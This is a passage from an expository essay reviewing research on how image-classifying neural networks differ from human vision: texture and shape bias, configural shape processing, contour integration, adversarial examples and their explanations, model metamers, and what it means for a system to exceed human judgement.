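In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tests whether this inflated the measured preference for texture. The experimenters replaced the background with white, then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. Part of the preference measured in the original experiment may therefore reflect how much of each cue the images contained.

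Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to how the human answers were collected. People answered by clicking on icons, which show an object's shape and so may have steered them towards shape. The researchers instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy dropped, which avoided forcing a choice between two conflicting answers. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small features such as a corner or a short stretch of edge.

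A network's shape-bias score also depends on the objects used to test it. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that networks showed less shape bias on novel stimuli than on adapted versions of the images from Geirhos's experiment.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, that because shape bias is a ratio, it rises both when a network gets better at shape and when it gets worse at texture. Suppose a network gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 that match neither. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If after retraining it gives 20 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 60 that match neither, its shape bias rises to 20/40, or 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

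These objections affect the size of the difference more than its direction. Baker's silhouettes confined the texture to the object, and VGG-19 still seldom named the shape. But "texture bias" is probably too simple a description. Burgert's finding suggests that the important contrast may be between small features and the whole object, since a network that uses local edges is using a kind of shape.

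### Whether shape bias brings robustness

Geirhos and colleagues thought a preference for shape might explain why people cope so well with distortion. Noise, rain and snow can easily disturb an object's texture, but its shape stays much the same. If they were right, a network with a more human-like shape bias should also be more robust to distortion.

Their own results gave this some support. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion tested, and approached human accuracy, although neither had trained on any of the distortions. They also trained a network on both repainted and ordinary photographs and tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost and motion blur. It did better than the ordinary network on 13 of them, and the overall error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3.

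In the same experiment, the network trained only on repainted pictures was worse than the ordinary network at recognising blurred images, even though its shape bias had risen from 22% to 81%. This exception counts against the general claim. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings contained too many sharp edges, which the network had learned to depend on. Its first-guess accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs, and then again on ordinary photographs, raised that accuracy to 76.7%.

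The gains in robustness may instead come from the much more varied images that repainting exposes the network to. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021). They trained networks on different combinations of natural images, edge maps and repainted images, so that shape bias and exposure to varied styles did not always increase together. They found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness to corruption, and concluded that the variation in style had made the networks more robust and that the higher shape bias was a by-product.

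Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, shape bias correlated with robustness to noise at 0.62. It therefore accounts for a little over a third of the variation in robustness between networks (0.62 squared is about 0.38). Its correlation with reliance on the object instead of the background was only 0.32. These figures don't contradict Mummadi's, because networks that differ in size, design and training data can have both shape bias and robustness to noise without one causing the other. Someone choosing a network could treat a high shape bias as weak evidence that it will handle noise well, but testing it on noisy images would be safer.

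### The arrangement of parts

A network can favour shape over texture without using the shape of the whole object. It might recognise a bear from the curve of an ear and the outline of a paw, wherever they appeared in the picture. Psychologists use the term "configural processing" for sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together.

In another experiment, Baker and colleagues altered the displays in two ways. When they disrupted the overall shape but preserved the local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When they changed the contour locally and kept the overall shape, people classified the objects without difficulty, but the networks no longer could. This is evidence that people and networks used different information, even though shape was the only cue available.

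In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tried a similar manipulation on animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that an animal might face one way above the cut and the other way below it. This reduced people's accuracy but not the networks'. The networks remained insensitive to the arrangement even after changes to their training and design intended to make them more like the brain. Doshi and colleagues note two limitations of the method, that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and that solid black silhouettes can hide subtler differences in arrangement.

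Doshi and colleagues' test uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles in different orders. For example, the tiles might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The researchers made each pair with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise from a random image in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated how to make the image look more like one object in its original order and more like the other when rearranged, and the algorithm combined the two estimates.

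A network earns credit for a pair only if it names both objects:

configural shape score = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two pictures in pair i, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are their correct categories, and f gives the network's answer. The bracket equals 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. There are nine categories, so guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that used only which tiles were present would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Weakening its response to texture would not raise its score, so this measure avoids the ambiguity in the shape-bias score.

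| Network | How it learned | First-guess accuracy on ImageNet | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | From labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | From labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From photographs without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | From images paired with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are vision transformers of similar size with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP's configural score is more than three times as high. A buyer who compared only their ImageNet accuracy would miss this difference. The highest scores approached the human level, and all came from transformers that had learned either from text or from unlabelled images. The BagNets scored poorly, so the other networks probably did not succeed by using small clues at the joins between tiles.

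Doshi and colleagues also examined three methods for raising shape bias: training on repainted images, training on adversarial examples, and passing on only the strongest activity in each layer. All three raised it considerably but had little or no effect on the configural score. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

The configural score also predicted robustness to noise better than shape bias did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.62. It was much better at predicting reliance on the object instead of the background, at 0.76 against 0.32. This doesn't prove that configural processing makes networks robust, because the high scorers also differ from the rest in their training material, which could have improved configural processing and robustness separately.

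The researchers did find evidence of how the high scorers work. At each layer of a transformer, a calculation called attention updates the numbers that represent one patch by mixing in numbers from other patches. When the researchers restricted this mixing in DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the configural score dropped sharply, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on more distant patches. ViT-B/16 depended much less on distant patches.

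The conference abstract *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that the high-scoring networks keep information about where each patch belongs until late in processing. A network needs that information to combine distant parts into a whole.

### Silhouettes filled with crosses

The anagram pictures still contain painted detail inside the outline. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues removed such detail from some of their images. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They made several versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Others were filled with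 many small copies of an object, which preserved the object's internal details but destroyed its large outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the versions. All the networks did worse than people when the silhouette was the only cue to the object's identity. The networks trained on images and text together were the most human-like overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the object's global shape or presented that shape alone.

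In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still easily name what the outlines showed, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that networks labelled the outlines of cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

These mistakes make some sense, because crossword puzzles and chain mail are both ImageNet categories and a picture full of small crosses does resemble them. As with Geirhos's images, the test had two plausible cues and the experimenters counted only one as correct. The plain silhouettes are stronger evidence of a weakness, because they contain no competing pattern. But neither news report gives accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much less accurate the best networks were than people.

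Networks trained with text may be good at combining detailed parts into a whole but poor at recognising a whole without detailed parts, which would explain the apparent conflict between these results and their success on anagrams. Combining parts might be enough to recognise an ordinary photograph but not a figure against the light. Kato and He's team connected their findings to driving in fog and at dusk, when people fall back on rough outlines. The application is plausible, but silhouettes on a screen differ from photographs taken in fog, and some recent networks outperform people on certain distorted images.

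### Solid objects and broken outlines

Most of these tests present shape as a flat outline, but people also get it from shading, shadows and the contours inside an object. A test that leaves out these cues might underestimate how well networks use shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) gave computer models of solid objects unsuitable textures and produced 120,000 images of them from many viewpoints. People were still much better than networks at classifying the images, so the difference does not arise only because flat outlines lack cues that networks need.

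In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could join up an outline with gaps. They showed 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Some pictures showed the outline as scattered line segments, which indicate the direction of the contour, and others as scattered dots of light, which do not. People first saw a very fragmentary outline, which the experimenters gradually filled in until the viewer could identify the object.

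People and networks were both perfect on the original colour photographs. Some networks had trouble with complete outlines, and all of them did far worse than people on the fragments. Human accuracy on the fragments ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much was missing. Most networks stayed only slightly above chance (about 8% with 12 choices) however much of the outline was missing. Like people, some networks did better with line segments than with dots, so they were making some use of direction.

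The procedure may have favoured people slightly, since they could carry a guess from one version of an object to the next, but this is unlikely to explain why most networks stayed near chance even when the outlines were relatively complete. A network's ability to join contours also seemed unrelated to its general ability to recognise objects. This agrees with the anagram results, in which two networks with almost equal ImageNet accuracy had very different configural scores. The contour results also raise doubts about how far the success of the best transformers extends, because assembling 16 large tiles does not require bridging gaps in a line.

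This weakness is not inevitable. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes research at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which networks learned to link fragments of edges into outlines. These networks had no feedback connections, which some researchers had thought necessary for the task. They performed best after training on gently curved contours, the kind that people detect most easily. Engineers could therefore train a network to join contours, but ordinary training on photographs does little to develop this ability because photographs usually contain easier cues.

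## Images that people and networks see differently

The tests with silhouettes and broken outlines removed cues that networks rely on. Experimenters can also leave an image looking the same to a person and still change a network's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how to do this and named the altered images adversarial examples. (Sutskever was one of the co-authors.) They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

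minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change and f gives the network's label. The altered pixel values must stay within the normal brightness range. Backpropagation makes the search practical because it can calculate how the error depends on each pixel value as well as on each weight. The search adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search succeeded for every image tried, on every network in the study. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, which is very hard to see, and the network classified a whole set of altered photographs as "ostrich".

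The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in two of the same networks. Even noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, left about half of them correctly labelled.

Adversarial examples made for one digit-recognition network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Some worked on networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker can therefore build examples on one network and try them on another whose weights are secret. This transfer also suggests that the weakness has causes beyond the details of a single training run.

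### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may move each value by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

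change in score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

Here m is the average absolute weight. A person might notice e, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels, n, but the change in the score grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has three. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, which is a single step on the scale of an ordinary image file, then:

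change in score = 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "panda" over "gibbon". A classifier that is 95% sure of "panda" has a score of about 2.9. Subtracting 5.9 gives about −3.0, so the classifier is now 95% sure of "gibbon".

Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, random changes typically shift the score by 1/255 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The attacker's changes shift it by nearly 400 times as much.

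Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many deep networks, though not linear, are close to it, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this with an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It uses backpropagation once to find which direction to move each pixel value to increase the error, then moves every value by the same amount in its chosen direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the best-known example, a change of 0.007 per value switched a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

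The success of such a crude attack supports the linear account, but later work complicates it. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that a path in the adversarial direction is less linear than one in a random direction. This contradicts the strict version of the account. A looser version could still hold if functions in neighbouring regions have similar slopes, because small changes would then still add up.

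A network can also be vulnerable before it has learned anything. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. So part of the vulnerability may come from how networks combine many inputs, regardless of their training data.

### Patterns that people do not use

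Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different explanation, which concerns the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

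It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set:

average of [smallest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such a feature because the loss function doesn't account for what an attacker could do. The network can rely on a pattern too faint for people to see as much as it relies on a tail or a pair of ears.

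To show that photographs really contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all appeared to have the wrong label.

1. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and chose a new label for it, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They put it in a new training set with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the photographs.
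4. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose each new label at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The fixed rule is the more demanding test, because a network that learned from the visible animal would label real dogs as cats. They used two image collections, CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet.

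| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks did better than the 10% that guessing would yield on CIFAR-10, so they had learned something true about dogs and cats from pictures whose labels would look wrong to a person. They must have learned it from the alterations, so the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

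Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already resistant to attack. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way became fairly resistant too. Ordinary training thus produced either a vulnerable or a resistant network, depending on the data.

This helps explain transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns. These patterns are also harder to deal with than most shortcuts, because someone looking through the training photographs could notice the grass behind the cows but not a pattern too faint to see.

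The experiment shows that such patterns exist and that networks can use them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show these patterns cause every adversarial example, and they cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't exploit them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. The theorem about random networks also suggests that adversarial examples can arise without these patterns, since an untrained network has not learned any patterns from data.

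Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, which would make them less strange than they first appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they were as useful as ordinary features.

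### Training on adversarial examples

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

cost = average of [largest loss on x + δ, over all permitted δ]

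Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple form of this, giving equal weight to ordinary digits and to adversarial versions that they kept regenerating during training. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% or higher, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel out. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a user could not rely on low confidence as a warning. The test also used the same quick attack as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the network would fare against a slower and more thorough search.

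This training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. In general, though, Ilyas and colleagues expect that it may reduce accuracy, because the network gives up patterns that help it with ordinary images. Whether accuracy has to fall depends on the data, and they describe a case where a network could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training would not produce such a network.

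The defence also depends on which changes the engineers allow. They usually allow small changes to pixel values, since these are easy to define and leave the object recognisable. A network that tolerates them may still fail when the object appears at an unusual angle. The tests with visual anagrams showed that adversarial training does not give a network human-like shape perception in general.

### Whether the same images affect people

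If adversarial changes contain real information about another class, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to produce this effect. They gave ten networks a first stage that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then made changes that fooled all ten at once. The changes moved each colour value by 32 levels out of 255, which people could notice, but which did not alter what they took the image to show when they had time to look.

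The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that masked it, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures were unaltered. In others, the researchers turned the adversarial pattern upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of distortion the same, but the upside-down pattern changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images. If people made more errors with the pattern the right way up, the loss of image quality alone could not easily explain the difference.

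In the session with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on pictures with the upside-down pattern. The researchers also showed pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and made people choose between cat and dog. People chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the adversarial pattern influenced their choices as well as making the pictures harder to see.

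The effect was much smaller in people than in networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which the adversarial pattern raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down one. Elsayed's attack succeeded against the two test networks 57% to 89% of the time. In a version with no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the adversarial pattern and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that the pattern may sometimes simply have hidden an important part of the picture.

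Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph, such as a photograph of an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, so even a slight influence could affect the choice. When pixel values changed by no more than 2 levels out of 255, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a network that had not been used to make the alterations matched 85.3% of the time.

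The human result is statistically reliable, with nearly 400 participants, but the effect is small, at about two extra choices in every hundred. It supports the idea that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns in natural images, but gives no reason to think that people are vulnerable in practice the way networks are. People still made few errors when asked to name what was in an altered picture.

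Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out which labels a network had given to images. Many of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Participants were told that a machine had given surprising answers and were asked to pick its label for each image. When they chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition can be a reliable guide to how machines classify images, including images designed to fool them.

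The 88% is a proportion of people, and it doesn't show how often each of them agreed with the network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) recalculated the results. The 88% included everyone who matched the network on at least 2 of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one. Counted this way, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would appear to agree with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the images or more.

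Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from simple properties such as colour. One pattern that a network classified as a volcano contained a glowing orange curve, which would help anyone choosing between "volcano" and three random labels. The curve didn't help when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share that property. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar. Guessing would yield 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels with more than 99% confidence.

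Dujmović and colleagues also made images resembling television static, which networks labelled confidently. People agreed with the networks' labels for these images no more often than expected by chance. In another experiment, the researchers picked images on which ten networks mostly agreed with one another, but people agreed with the networks no more than before.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight more than a difference in how people recognise objects, because the change can be too small for a screen to display. This is a fair point about the faintest alterations, but as Dujmović and colleagues reply, networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can see those changes.

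These experiments are also of limited use for deciding whether a network is reliable. Participants knew that the network had given a surprising answer and only had to work out which one. A hospital or carmaker needs to know in advance which images will cause errors, and explaining errors afterwards would not provide that information.

### Different images that a network treats alike

Adversarial examples are images that look alike to people but that a network treats as different. Researchers have also looked for the reverse, images that a network treats as equivalent but people don't. In a 2023 study, Jenelle Feather and colleagues did this with what they called model metamers. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. To make a model metamer, the experimenter adjusts an artificial image until it produces the same activity in a chosen layer of a network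 as a natural photograph.

If a network discarded the same information as a person, its metamers would still look to a person like the object in the photograph. According to the summary in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), Feather's team found that metamers from the last layers of standard networks were unintelligible to people and to other networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier for people to recognise.

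A standard network can correctly label a photograph of a cup and give the same label to an image no person would call a cup. Its correct answers on photographs therefore don't show that it has a human-like idea of what a cup is. This difference is a more serious problem for the argument from likeness than errors caused by adversarial attacks.

A metamer has to match the original closely in one layer. Tausani and colleagues instead looked for the most extreme images that a network would accept. Their method has two goals:

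1. Make the new image as different as possible from the original at one stage of the network (the "stretch").
2. Keep the output for the original category, such as "cup", as close as possible to what it was (the "squeeze").

A second network generates candidate images. An evolutionary algorithm scores them on both goals and uses the best to produce the next batch. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The search doesn't fully preserve the network's output. In one test on an adversarially trained network, the output for the category fell by 34% on average, although the images had moved further from their originals than typical ImageNet photographs are from one another.

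The researchers then asked 25 people to identify such images, made from photographs in 12 categories. At all three stages, people recognised the adversarially trained network's images more often than the standard network's. The gap narrowed when the stretch was in a deeper layer, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier.

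Adversarial training therefore made the network's tolerance for changes in pixels more human-like but did less for its tolerance of more abstract changes, roughly as one would expect from a procedure that alters only pixels. However, the result may depend on how the training limits the pixel changes. The network in this test was trained against changes limited in total size. When a network was instead trained against changes limited in each separate value, its images stayed recognisable, or became more so, as the stretch moved deeper. The observers in that comparison were other networks with the same kind of training, so it is not yet clear whether people would also find the images recognisable.

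### Opponents and ordinary conditions

Adversarial examples remain a problem more than twelve years after their discovery, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical treatment. Adversarial training is one way to make networks more resistant. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which larger training sets, learning several tasks at once, or added feedback connections also helped. Vision-language models, too, take in images through a trained network, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how to change each pixel to mislead the model. A model that handles ordinary photographs well could still be easy to attack.

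The main limitation of this evidence is that a network's error rate under attack doesn't estimate its error rate in everyday use. An attacker searches for the worst possible change to an image, while the changes caused by rain, dust and camera noise aren't chosen to produce errors. In the panda example, a random change moved the score by about 0.015 and a chosen one by 5.9. A network could therefore misread every image an attacker prepares and still be right about nearly all the images from a clinic or a road.

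The faintest attacks are also fragile. Zhou and Firestone point out that slightly rotating or resizing the image usually restores the original label, so a car's vision system would almost certainly not mislabel such an image if it photographed one in the street. Visible alterations are a more practical danger. Attackers have made stickers that cause a network to label a banana as a toaster, and textured solid objects that networks misread from several angles. A low average error rate offers little protection when somebody gains from an error, as a smuggler does at a baggage scanner, because that person can look for the cases the network gets wrong and use them repeatedly.

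Adversarial examples matter even when nobody is attacking. Nic Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples follow from ordinary mistakes. In their account, images have so many pixel values that any classifier that sometimes errs on randomly distorted images will also err on some images close to those it gets right. If so, reducing errors on noisy images should also make attacks harder.

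The other reason comes from the mislabelled photographs. Part of a network's accuracy can depend on patterns that people cannot see, and a new camera or a different method of compressing files could weaken those patterns. The pictures would look as good as ever to the staff who check them, so the operator would have to measure the network's accuracy again on labelled images from the new equipment.

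## What it means for a system to exceed human judgement

The argument from design does not need networks to see as people do. Its first two premises are that engineers build learned systems to exceed human judgement, and that on tests the systems do exceed it. But "exceeds human judgement" can mean at least four things:

1. The developers intend the system to do better than people.
2. The system has a higher average score than particular people on a particular test.
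3. The system is right on nearly every item that people get right.
4. The system does better than people in conditions that the test did not cover.

### Intentions, averages and individual cases

OpenAI exists to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the Charter came out in April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summarised the company's aim as making machines smarter than people. A later company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

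So the first premise is true of at least one prominent developer. But both definitions are qualified, one by "most" and the other by "generally", so a system could satisfy either and still be worse than people at some kinds of work. They also describe a company's long-term goal, which is very weak evidence about a particular scanner or camera.

The other three claims are easier to tell apart in symbols. Let m(x) be 1 if the machine labels image x correctly and 0 if it does not, and define h(x) the same way for a person. As before, p(x) is the probability of image x in the test, and q(x) is its probability in use.

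Higher average: Σ p(x) · m(x) > Σ p(x) · h(x)

Nearly every case: m(x) ≥ h(x) for almost every x

New conditions: Σ q(x) · m(x) > Σ q(x) · h(x)

A machine that was at least as good as people on every image would do at least as well as them under any mix of conditions. If it is as good only on almost every image, the exceptions may be rare in the test but common in use. The claim that a machine is better on average is weaker still, because it can be true of a machine that does worse than people on many images and better on slightly more.

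A test average does limit the errors in use if the mix changes only moderately. Suppose that no image becomes more than c times as probable as it was in the test, so that q(x) ≤ c · p(x). Then:

error rate in use = Σ q(x) · (1 − m(x)) ≤ c × error rate in the test

If c were 10, a machine that errs on 1% of test images would err on at most 10% of images in use. In the earlier example of heavy snow, the share of rare conditions rose tenfold and the machine's error rate roughly tripled, from 5.12% to 15.2%, which is well below the limit. But if the test contained almost no images of some kind, c can be so large that the limit is useless.

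### Learning more than the labellers know

A network can name objects more accurately than people can, even when people supplied all its labels, because labellers' mistakes partly cancel out when made independently.

Suppose five people choose between two labels for each image, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

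A network that learned to reproduce these votes would beat every one of the five. Now suppose instead that 10% of the images mislead all five people, perhaps because a harmless snake looks like a venomous one. To average 80% overall, each person must be right on 88.9% of the remaining images. The majority is then right on 98.85% of those, and on none of the misleading ones:

0.9 × 98.85% + 0.1 × 0% = 89.0%

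Adding more labellers would push the first figure towards 100%, but the second could never pass 90%.

Training can cancel errors even when only one person labels each image. Suppose a labeller calls 800 of 1,000 cat photographs "cat" and the other 200 "dog", and the photographs are so similar that nothing in them indicates which labels are wrong. If the network gives "cat" a probability of q for all of them, the standard loss function averages −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. The network answers with its most probable label, so it calls every photograph a cat and is more accurate than the labeller. (A large network may also memorise the 200 errors, which would reduce this benefit.) But if the labeller mistakes every husky for a wolf, the error follows from what is in the picture, and the network learns it too.

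Researchers can improve on a plain vote by giving better labellers more weight. With two equally common labels and independent errors, the best weight for someone who is right with probability a is log(a / (1 − a)). This is 2.20 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the first outweighs five of the second. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers collected five judgements on each proposed label for ImageNet's validation images, the labelled photographs used for testing. They used a method by Dawid and Skene to estimate each rater's error rate from the ratings themselves. This did better than majority voting, which accepted only 71.8% of the correct labels. For animal classes, which often call for expert knowledge, they also counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater.

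Neither voting nor weighting can detect a mistake that everyone makes. If the same five people also write the answer key for the test, the key will contain their shared mistakes. In the second example, a network that copied the majority exactly would score 100% against that key while being wrong on 11% of the images, and a network that classified the misleading images correctly would score lower. A tester needs a more accurate source of answers than the labellers to find out whether a system has exceeded them.

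### Labels that come from outcomes

Later events can supply such answers. Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts, such as whether a student would do well in training or a prisoner would reoffend on parole, could be checked against what later happened. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts. One likely reason is that experts, unlike formulas, do not always give the same answer to the same facts.

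Meehl also gave an example of how a good formula can fail. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this can make a better prediction than the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have played any part in fitting it. The formula can still have the better record over a year of evenings, so it exceeds human judgement on average but not in nearly every case.

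In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to judges in New York City, who decide which defendants to jail before trial. They trained a model to predict from court records whether a released defendant would fail to appear. In their simulations, jailing the defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest would have cut failures to appear by about a quarter with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by about 42% with no increase in failures to appear.

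Outcome labels exist only for defendants whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. If judges noticed warning signs in the courtroom that never reached the records, the model would underestimate the risk of the people they jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar cases. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the model choose which of them to jail until it matched the strict judges' jailing rate. The labels still cover only the outcome that researchers choose to record, and judges may care about others.

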